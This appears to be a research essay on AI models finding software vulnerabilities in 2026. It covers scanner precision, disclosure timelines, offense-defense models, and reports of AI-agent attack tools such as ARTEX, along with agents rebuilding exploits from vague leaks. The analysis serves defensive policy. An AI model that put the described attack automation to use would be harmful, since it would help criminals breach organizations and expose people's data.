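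In October, Anthropic launched a service that sends projects reports directly from its strongest models, without reviewing the reports first. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. By the time of the launch, Poireault reports, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

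The service gets reports to maintainers sooner, but someone still has to check them. It also seems to have created extra work. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports sent directly to maintainers because many of them duplicated its other findings. Some projects must have received the same bug more than once, and only a person who read both reports closely would have noticed.

TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects and partly to automate scanning and patching. The credits pay for a model's work, which may help with writing patches, but they don't directly pay maintainers to review those patches.

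Maintainers will also soon have less time between a private report and publication. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for all others, starting with reports sent on January 1, 2027. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details.

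Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that when a model can find a flaw, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. It also argues that models can now help write the fixes. It concedes that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and promises to include a patch or workaround where possible, agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and allow more time for flaws that nobody can fix quickly. Unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner, are exempt.

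Anthropic has not always kept to the old deadline either. In November it acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A deadline speeds up repairs only if maintainers have time to meet it, and the backlog suggests that many don't.

### Firefox, curl and GitHub's pilot

The best single result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The number is better evidence than a count of candidates because Mozilla's own developers judged these flaws worth fixing. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it didn't find any entirely new classes of flaw.

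The tenfold increase is weaker evidence of a difference between the two models, because Mozilla may have searched longer, spent more or covered more of the code the second time. The count also excludes the wrong reports that Mozilla's developers had to read.

Results were very different for curl, a data transfer tool that a great many other programs rely on. In spring, Mythos Preview reported five findings as confirmed. After hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

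By November, Anthropic had sent curl another 45 reports, this time through OSS Scanner. VulnCheck gives the status of the 34 that were public by then: 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine had no verdict yet. Of the 25 with a verdict, 24% were vulnerabilities. Depending on the other nine, the share for all 34 will be between 18% and 44%.

The 34 public reports may not be typical of all 45. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what KIberblick quotes as an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. More serious reports still go to the team privately, so the 11 that were not public could include the most important.

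Precision of 24% at curl and 94% on Anthropic's dashboard can both be accurate. The dashboard covers findings that outside firms had chosen to review, with priority for the most severe, and it counts as real some bugs that a maintainer would reject. The curl reports were unfiltered. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had already used several AI scanners, so it probably had few flaws left to find. Because precision falls as flaws become rarer, the same tool should produce a larger share of wrong reports on a well-tested program than on a neglected one.

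Filtering can greatly reduce how much maintainers have to read. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and sent six open-source projects a total of 99 checked, private reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in 20 became a report. The rest may have included duplicates, minor bugs and real flaws that nobody managed to reproduce, as well as false alarms, so filtering this strictly could leave some real flaws unreported.

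KIberblick runs a small scanning project in which it checks each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. That is eight findings per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, but the share fixed is more than six times Anthropic's. KIberblick believes careful checking is the reason, and it may well be right. The projects it scanned could also be more responsive, or the flaws it found easier to repair, and KIberblick, which made the comparison, has an interest in the result.

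### More CVEs and more spending

Single projects can be unusual, so Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organizations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It counted the high and critical vulnerabilities they published in the CVE catalog each month and compared the counts with the monthly average for 2025. The organizations published about 2.4 times that average in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May.

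The increase coincides with the start of the project, but Epoch AI warns against crediting the new model with all of it. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and OpenAI was funding a similar program. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. According to AISLE, a security startup, certain small open models also spot a number of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. Recognizing a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it from scratch, so this is only modest evidence about what small models could discover alone.

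CVE entries appear some time after a flaw's discovery, so Epoch AI expected the later totals to grow. The delay also means that some of April's entries probably came from searches that began before the project's public launch. The rise is good evidence that the organizations found, or at least published, many more serious flaws than before. Separating the model's effect from the money's would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

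### Why scans show detection but not understanding

Cichoń and Dmitruk found that recent models usually gave the same verdict on a vulnerable function and its patched version. But models of the same generation find hundreds of real flaws. These results are compatible, mainly because a scan can test a suspected flaw before it is counted as real.

Anthropic concentrated on memory errors in its earlier searches because they are easy to confirm. The program crashes or a sanitizer reports the error, and the model then sorts the crashes and removes repeats. With a check like this, even an inaccurate detector can produce confirmed reports that are mostly correct. For example, a model might scan a million functions, 1,000 of them vulnerable, and flag 20% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the safe ones on first reading. An agent then tries to trigger each suspected flaw. If it confirms half of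 the real flaws and wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of the others, about 100 of the 110 confirmed flaws are real.

| Invented example | Real flaws | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reading | 200 | 99,900 | 0.2% |
| After running the code | 100 | 10 | 91% |

The maintainers would receive 100 real vulnerabilities and very few false alarms. But the system missed 900 of the 1,000 flaws, and its first reading barely distinguished vulnerable code from secure code. A test on isolated functions measures only that first reading, while a dashboard of confirmed findings reflects the whole process. Real agents are probably much more selective than this system, since trying to prove 100,000 suspicions would be expensive. But the high share of confirmed findings can't show how selective they are.

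Unlike controlled tests, scans of real software also don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. At curl, the single flaw found in spring could mean that the code had few flaws or that the model missed others. The six flaws confirmed in autumn suggest that it missed some, unless later changes to the code introduced them.

Some of the findings are harder to explain by trial and error. By a count of the bug classes on Anthropic's dashboard, about 70% of the published CVE entries in early November were memory errors, and roughly a quarter were logic errors. In wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, Mythos Preview found a flaw that could let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A program with this kind of flaw keeps running normally, so a sanitizer does not detect it. To find it, a model has to notice that the code accepts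 something it should reject, which is much closer to understanding what the program means than causing a crash is.

Several of the memory errors also support this, because they had survived for years in heavily tested software. If random inputs were enough to expose them, fuzzers would probably have found them long ago. A model may still have recognized a mistake because it resembles a published one, as mistakes in checking certificates often do. Mozilla's remark that it saw no new classes of flaw is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with a model reading code carefully and finding the kinds of mistakes people make.

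The scans and the controlled tests also used different models, since many of the poor results in the tests came from small or older ones. A scan counts as a success if it finds some real flaws, even if the model would still report them after the code was repaired. Anthropic's totals include 629 flaws with patches, but they don't show how often its models would do this.

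## Theories of whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that can find a flaw for a program's maintainers can also find it for an attacker. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about who gains more when vulnerabilities become easier to find. The answer depends heavily on how many flaws defenders can fix before anyone exploits them. Better detection favors attackers if defenders fix little of what they find, but it eventually favors defenders if they fix nearly all of it.

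Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offense-defense balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compares how much each side has to invest to win. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn distinguishes several meanings of the term and considers it more useful to ask whether and how AI shifts the balance.

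### The case for each side

*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) summarizes an economic case for defense made by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. Finding flaws used to require experts, whose scarcity protected a lot of flawed software. Automation removes that protection, but it also lets owners search their own code cheaply before release, and attackers never get to use the flaws that owners remove then. Chlipala also recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. A proof that no copy in the program can exceed its destination would rule out every such overflow, not just the one that a patch to `greet` removes.

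Defenders have some other advantages. The owner of a closed-source program has its source code, while attackers usually have only the compiled version. NCC Group, a security consultancy, argues that defenders can more easily use the most capable models, because attackers have to be careful not to expose themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities, so defenders could in principle remove them all.

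*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage because they need only one overlooked flaw and because critical infrastructure is slow to patch. Some systems can't be interrupted, some depend on old software, and some were made by companies that no longer exist. The security researcher Ross Anderson reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, which Rescorla describes in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* In this model, if a program has many flaws that are each hard to find, finding any one of them takes much less work than finding them all.

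Attackers can also tolerate failure better, since a failed attack usually does them little harm, while a bad repair can shut down a business. Repair is also slow, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that equal gains in AI speed up defenders less because they still have to build and test patches. For example, if an attack and a repair each take 30 days, and AI speeds up the whole attack tenfold but only the first ten days of the repair, the attack then takes three days and the repair takes 21.

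### A worked example

Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, and that attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them. Defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. For any flaw that attackers find, the probability that defenders have also found it and fixed it in time is *p* × *f*. On average, then, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

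*N* · *p* · (1 − *p* · *f*)

These are the results for an invented program with 100 flaws:

| Share each side finds (*p*) | All fixed in time (*f* = 1) | Half fixed in time (*f* = 0.5) | A tenth fixed in time (*f* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 42 | 56.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

Let *p* be the share of flaws each side finds, and *f* the share of the defenders' finds that they fix in time. If a better grasp of program semantics raised *p* from 0.6 to 0.9, the number of flaws attackers could use would fall from 24 to 9 with perfect repair (*f* = 1), but rise from about 56 to 82 with *f* = 0.1. The number would stay the same at *f* = 2/3. If *f* is one half or less, every improvement in finding flaws gives attackers more to use. Even with perfect repair, improvements help attackers until each side finds half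 the flaws.

If attackers were left with nine usable flaws on average, they would have at least one in more than 99.9% of cases. With perfect repair, each side would have to find about 99.3% of the flaws for attackers to have an even chance of being left with none. However, one usable flaw is often not enough for an attack. On ExploitGym, turning on the standard defenses stopped most of the exploits that had worked without them.

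The example depends on several assumptions that often fail in practice:

- **Equal skill.** Defenders may get a better model first. If they find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 60%, attackers can use only six with perfect repair. With *f* = 0.1 they can still use about 55, so a head start is worth little without repairs.
- **Equally hard flaws.** Suppose that each side finds 90% of the 50 easiest flaws and 30% of the 50 hardest, which is still 60% overall. With perfect repair, attackers can then use 15 flaws instead of 24, because both sides tend to find the easy ones.
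- **Secrecy.** Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it before everyone has installed the patch. If defenders published everything they found but had fixed only a tenth of it in time, attackers could use 78 flaws at *p* = 0.6 and 90 at *p* = 0.9.
- **A fixed number of flaws.** Developers keep adding code, and some patches add new flaws.
- **Flaws as the limit on attacks.** *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are more vulnerabilities available than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If AI lets them attack more targets, harm could rise even while the number of usable flaws falls.

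### How often people find the same flaw

The benefit of a repair depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw. Rescorla's paper, published in 2005, asks whether somebody who finds a flaw should report it at all. Reporting it leads to a patch, but the announcement also lets attackers exploit machines whose owners haven't installed the patch yet. Let C<sub>pub</sub> be the cost of those attacks. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumes the worst, that this would be an attacker, who would first use it in secret at a cost of C<sub>priv</sub> before it became public anyway. If *p*<sub>r</sub> is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected cost only when

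*p*<sub>r</sub> · (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If the secret and public attacks cost the same, for example, rediscovery has to be more than 50% likely.

Reporting flaws could still help in the long run if it gradually left fewer to find. Discoveries should then decline as a program ages, so Rescorla looked for a decline in a public database of vulnerabilities. The data showed no statistically reliable decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

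The paper concludes that the data can't rule out a constant rate of discovery, but this doesn't show that flaws never run out. Each of the four programs had only 39 to 111 flaws, too few to reveal a slow decline. The number of people searching may also have grown, which would hide a decline. Two decades later, *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) still calls the question open.

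Rescorla also assumed that different people find flaws more or less at random. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the question hadn't been studied enough.

Two studies from 2017 provided better data. In one, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND announced their report in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). The security company Flashpoint quotes the report's finding that a zero-day stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. Other people found and published only 5.76% of them within a year, and under 1% within 90 days.

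The second study, *Taking Stock* by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), found more overlap. It covered more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same vulnerability. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Only two of the 57 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL were rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

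RAND's yearly rate isn't directly comparable with the percentages from Herr and colleagues, which are shares of all the flaws they examined. The two studies also drew on different kinds of flaws. RAND's zero-days came from a private collection, and people who collect exploits may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that somebody had reported to the maker, and they could observe a second report only until the flaw became public.

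A joint presentation of the two studies at Black Hat, a security conference, offers two explanations for the low rates. There may be so many vulnerabilities that fixing one protects few people, or they may be so hard to find that a secret one is likely to stay secret. Either would be a reason for a government to keep some flaws for its own use. The argument against doing so is that even a small chance of someone else finding a serious flaw may be too great a risk.

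In the worked example, low overlap makes repair much less useful. If attackers find 60 flaws and defenders find only 12.7% of those, attackers still have about 52 even if defenders repair every flaw they find. If the two sides search independently, a low rediscovery rate also suggests that each finds only a small share of the flaws. Software would then be near the top of the table, where better detection helps attackers first. But these figures predate language models that can find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic now sees more cases of different people finding the same flaw.

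Tests with language models also show only partial overlap in the flaws they find. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gives models files containing flaws that AISLE's AI system had found and checks whether the models report those flaws. Scanning four times instead of once found about 12 to 20 more flaws per model, and dividing the scans among different models found even more. Defenders who use a single model will therefore miss some flaws that an attacker with another model can find.

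*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Mythos Preview when told which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a very small sample, but the results suggest that organizations with early access to Mythos Preview had a head start in May 2026. That lead may have been short, since public models started finding the V8 flaw in Xint's tests after about two months.

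### What formal models add

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. In their model of software vulnerabilities, added investment favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high enough. The perfect-repair column in the worked example follows the same pattern. Other technologies can behave differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military technologies, with missiles probably favoring offense.

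Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated testing and repair eventually stops every attack. The number of possible attacks must be finite, testers must keep having some chance of finding each one, repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics also applies to software flaws. For example, if testers have a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw in every round, a program with 100 flaws will have about ten left after 22 rounds and one after 44. If developers keep adding flaws, the program may never be free of them, even if testers eventually find each one.

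*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organizations whose software keeps gaining new flaws and whose staff can repair only a limited number at a time. Too many reports make the staff worse at choosing which to handle first, and an intruder can move between connected systems. In this model, faster discovery protects organizations only if they also repair faster, prioritize the flaws attackers are most likely to use, and have fewer connections between systems. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that the main constraint is shifting from finding flaws to checking reports and releasing repairs.

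Speeding up attackers and defenders equally can still change who wins. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while a flaw remains open. Defenders must both discover flaws and patch them faster than the number of attackers grows. In its numerical example, doubling the abilities of both sides raises the expected number of exploits from 34 to infinity, because patching speeds up but discovery becomes too slow to keep up with the growth in attackers. Discovery is the bottleneck in this example, whereas in Anthropic's scans flaws have been discovered faster than they are repaired.

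*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) formally models what happens once an attacker starts breaking in. The intruder has to get past several defenses without being detected. If there are ten and the intruder has an even chance of getting past each one, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI raises that chance from one half to two thirds, about one attempt in 58 succeeds, and it takes 17 defenses in total to restore the original odds. Small changes in the relative speed of attackers and defenders can therefore have a large effect, though organizations can counter them by adding defenses.

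Lohn's model doesn't predict which side AI will speed up more. Defenders can slow an attack by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often go slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) adds that attacks were automated long before attackers had language models. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, spread on its own to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers.

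These models help identify conditions under which a plausible argument fails, but they are little help in judging how likely those conditions are. Their results depend on assumed rates of discovery, attack and repair, and nobody has measured most of those rates well.

### Chismon's argument that AI helps attackers more

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

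An attacker has to answer questions such as whether an exploit is available for a particular flaw. A defender may know what to fix but still need money to replace an old server or permission to interrupt a service. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a consultant's account, Heaton (2026) points out that an AI product can't approve the budget or take the blame if something breaks.

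Martin (2026) reports the rest of Chismon's reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. Defensive work often has no such signal. Defenders also act on systems that people are using, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which limits how much defenders can automate.

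Chismon suggests that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarizing threat reports, and judge other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is building an automated defense system called Cyber Shield. The agency has been more optimistic elsewhere. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, it presents the latest models as a chance to "get ahead" of threats. In a joint post with the AI Security Institute, described in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, it explains how organizations can "retain a defender advantage".

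Chismon's argument applies much less to software that hasn't been released. A developer can run an agent on a separate copy of the program, where a failed repair harms nobody. The agent also gets some of the clear signals that attackers get, because a sanitizer reports memory errors and a test shows whether a known crash has stopped. Chlipala's argument is most convincing here, because if the developer repairs the flaw before release, no customer has to install a patch or interrupt a service. Restricting a new model to defenders at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can give them time to make these repairs. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that as the cost of searching approaches zero, such early access becomes the defenders' only head start.

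The reply is weaker for software already in use. Its owners still have to install every patch, and stopping a crash is poor evidence that a patch is correct. But attackers don't always get clear signals either, because they can tell that an exploit worked but often not whether anyone has noticed them.

An experiment cited by *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, partly tests Chismon's claim. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defense counted as successful only if it also kept the service available and prevented every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal. Chismon's argument would predict that defenders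 lose their clear lead when they have to do more than patch. The experiment doesn't test the political half of his argument, because agents in a contest don't need anyone's permission to act.

Chismon is therefore probably right about defending existing networks for now, and Chlipala's argument is stronger for new code. Most organizations depend on old software that other people wrote, so they could become less safe for some years even if new programs became much safer.

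### The quantities that decide the dispute

The most important quantity is the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix before attackers use them. That share depends on how long a working fix takes to reach users compared with how long an attack takes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time from getting access to a model to having tested, working protection.

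The overlap between the vulnerabilities attackers and defenders find matters nearly as much, and the 2017 estimates are too old to show how large it is now. Researchers could measure it by having separate teams search the same software with different models and budgets. They would need to report the overlap by severity, since two teams might find the same simple bugs but different serious ones.

In the long run, who gains more depends on whether developers remove flaws faster than they add them. A rise in the number of flaws found each month could come from better searching or worse code. Searching one unchanged program repeatedly, with the same effort each time, would show whether its flaws were running out.

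The last quantity is how much harm attackers can do with the flaws that remain. That depends on how many other defenses they have to get past, how many targets they can attack at once and how quickly somebody stops them. RUSI, a British defense research institute, published a commentary arguing that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will come to depend on work that AI can't yet do, such as operations that combine computers with physical equipment. In that case, better program understanding could make both sides much better at finding flaws but have little effect on which side wins.

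## The record of attacks and repairs

Attacks that use AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, after software makers had issued patches at record rates that summer. Official accounts mostly describe attackers getting in through stolen passwords, careless settings and familiar kinds of flaw. There is still little public evidence that AI has helped criminals break in by finding new vulnerabilities in widely used software. But many organizations leave flaws unpatched for months after they are published, and attackers sometimes start using them within a day.

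### From record patches to a rise in attacks

In the spring, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered long-hidden flaws (The Record). The updates came that summer. Microsoft, for example, broke its own record for security updates in three monthly releases in a row. On September 22, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

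Later accounts date the start of the rise to about that time or slightly before. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of an FBI alert from November, concerns ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to automate attacks. Attackers had been using it since at least August, and some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attacks on South Korean financial firms exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Some AI-assisted attacks were therefore already under way when Martin wrote, but probably too few were known to affect the overall picture.

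On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined agent software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel", and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It also judged that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

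The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and a presidential order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Skinner also reports that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

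None of these agencies gave a number of incidents. Their warnings are good evidence that attacks rose, but they don't show by how much.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published monthly figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from the country's privacy regulator, counts reports of personal data breaches caused by unauthorized access:

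| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous fiscal year, so companies filed about two thirds of that number in 16 days.

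The number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle personal data, both may report the same breach, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November 13 attack on KARTE, an information distribution service, that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. The same article cites a private survey that found 237 breach cases in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Those providers had fewer than ten cases a month until the summer.

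The table is an undercount for other reasons too. It leaves out breaches at government bodies and reports that go through other ministries, such as those from banks and telephone companies. The figures are also preliminary, and in 197 of the 830 October reports the company didn't yet know how many people the breach had affected.

The table is strong evidence that reported breaches rose, but it doesn't show how many involved AI. *Double Trouble* says only that people think AI tools helped with many of them.

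### How the attackers got in

An attacker can exploit a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, exploit a published flaw that the target hasn't patched, or get in without a software flaw, such as by logging in with a stolen password. A better understanding of program semantics helps most directly with finding unknown flaws. It can also help an attacker write an exploit for a published flaw, as agents had to do in ExploitBench, but it hardly helps an attacker who uses a stolen password.

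The official reports often mention passwords and careless settings. The FBI's December notice describes agents that combine several minor configuration errors to gain control of a system. It also describes attackers who try passwords in bulk or take over accounts that programs use to communicate with each other. The November alert describes a campaign in which attackers compromised a backup service, then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

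Models that can find new flaws often don't need them to break into a system. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most of these cases they got in by basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

According to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports*, Google found attackers using an AI system that exploits already patched flaws without human help.

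When the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, it may have meant kinds of weakness, not individual flaws. Many organizations run applications that they wrote themselves, and flaws in these rarely get a CVE entry. An agent that discovers that one such application returns customer records without requiring a password has found a vulnerability that nobody knew about, even though the kind of mistake is familiar. The agency's own example is an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years and that an agent can find in minutes. Finding such an interface usually depends more on persistence than on a close reading of code. AI's ability to find flaws therefore probably matters more in these attacks than the agency's wording suggests, but the attacks are weak evidence that agents succeeded because they understood program behavior.

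### How often attackers use the flaws that AI finds

By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier count of AI-discovered flaws in general, and says a VulnCheck researcher concluded in July that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. At a 1% rate, four or five of the 442 would be expected to have been exploited, and the difference between that and two could easily be chance.

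One percent may be a normal rate. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, counts 57,883 new CVE entries in the first eight months of 2026, while public catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities added 674, which is also roughly 1%. The site warns against dividing one number by the other, partly because CVE entries have multiplied as more organizations gained the right to issue them. The catalogs can also add flaws from earlier years. Even so, the figures give no reason to think that attackers avoid or particularly seek out the flaws AI finds.

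Coordinated disclosure may explain why there have been few attacks on the flaws Glasswing found, because it gives maintainers a chance to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. The flaws may also be hard to exploit, or attackers may have easier ways in. The count doesn't show which of these explanations apply. It also omits most unpatched findings and, as KIberblick points out, whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly.

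More importantly, defenders found all 442 flaws. If a criminal group used AI to find a flaw and kept it secret, nobody would credit it to Anthropic, and it might not have a CVE entry. VulnCheck's figure is therefore decent evidence that publishing these flaws has done little damage so far, but very weak evidence about what attackers find themselves.

### From a patch to its installation

A patch protects only the people who install it. Before doing so, an organization has to learn that the patch exists, work out which machines need it, check that it doesn't break anything else and schedule an interruption to service. Meanwhile, attackers can read the announcement and use the patch to locate the flaw.

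Moody's, the credit rating company, published figures on this delay in October. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median time from disclosure to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for others. Organizations seem to give priority to exploited flaws, but they patch them only about 20 days sooner.

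The data come from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate the record patches of the summer. Organizations may have become faster at patching since then, or fallen further behind because they have more to install. Moody's acknowledges that repair times may have changed and attackers may have become quicker.

Exploitation can begin much sooner than that. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports attacks on OpenEMR, a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck published a batch of CVE entries for OpenEMR on November 8. It also set up decoy copies of the vulnerable software in seven countries. Attackers started exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the CVE assignments. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses.

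An organization that takes three months to install a patch can't keep up with attackers who need one day. However, attackers used only six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws published that month, plus two older ones. The decoys were deliberately left unpatched, so the attacks on them don't show how many real clinics were vulnerable. These figures also don't show whether the attackers used AI.

A reader's comment on Schneier's blog cites a mean time to exploit of minus seven days from M-Trends, an annual report by Google's security company Mandiant. This would mean that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few extreme cases can produce such a mean. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, although nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. The mean is therefore a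 poor guide to how long an organization usually has to install a patch.

In the earlier worked example, the share of flaws that defenders fixed in time determined who gained from better detection. A median of 87 days is not enough to calculate that share. Attackers never use the great majority of published flaws, so repairing those slowly may do no harm, but even a week is too long for a flaw like those in OpenEMR. Knowing which few flaws attackers will choose could therefore protect users more than installing every patch somewhat sooner.

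### Rumors and coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure only works if a flaw stays secret while the software's maintainers fix it. Others, such as distributors, usually have to know about it too, and they agree to an embargo, a promise to publish nothing until the patch is ready. A vague leaked hint used to be fairly harmless, because someone still had to spend a long time finding the flaw.

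Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, found that AI agents can now discover an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). This would have allowed attacks well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that open-source projects need new procedures if a flaw can become an exploit this fast. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy's article calls for faster patches and releases.

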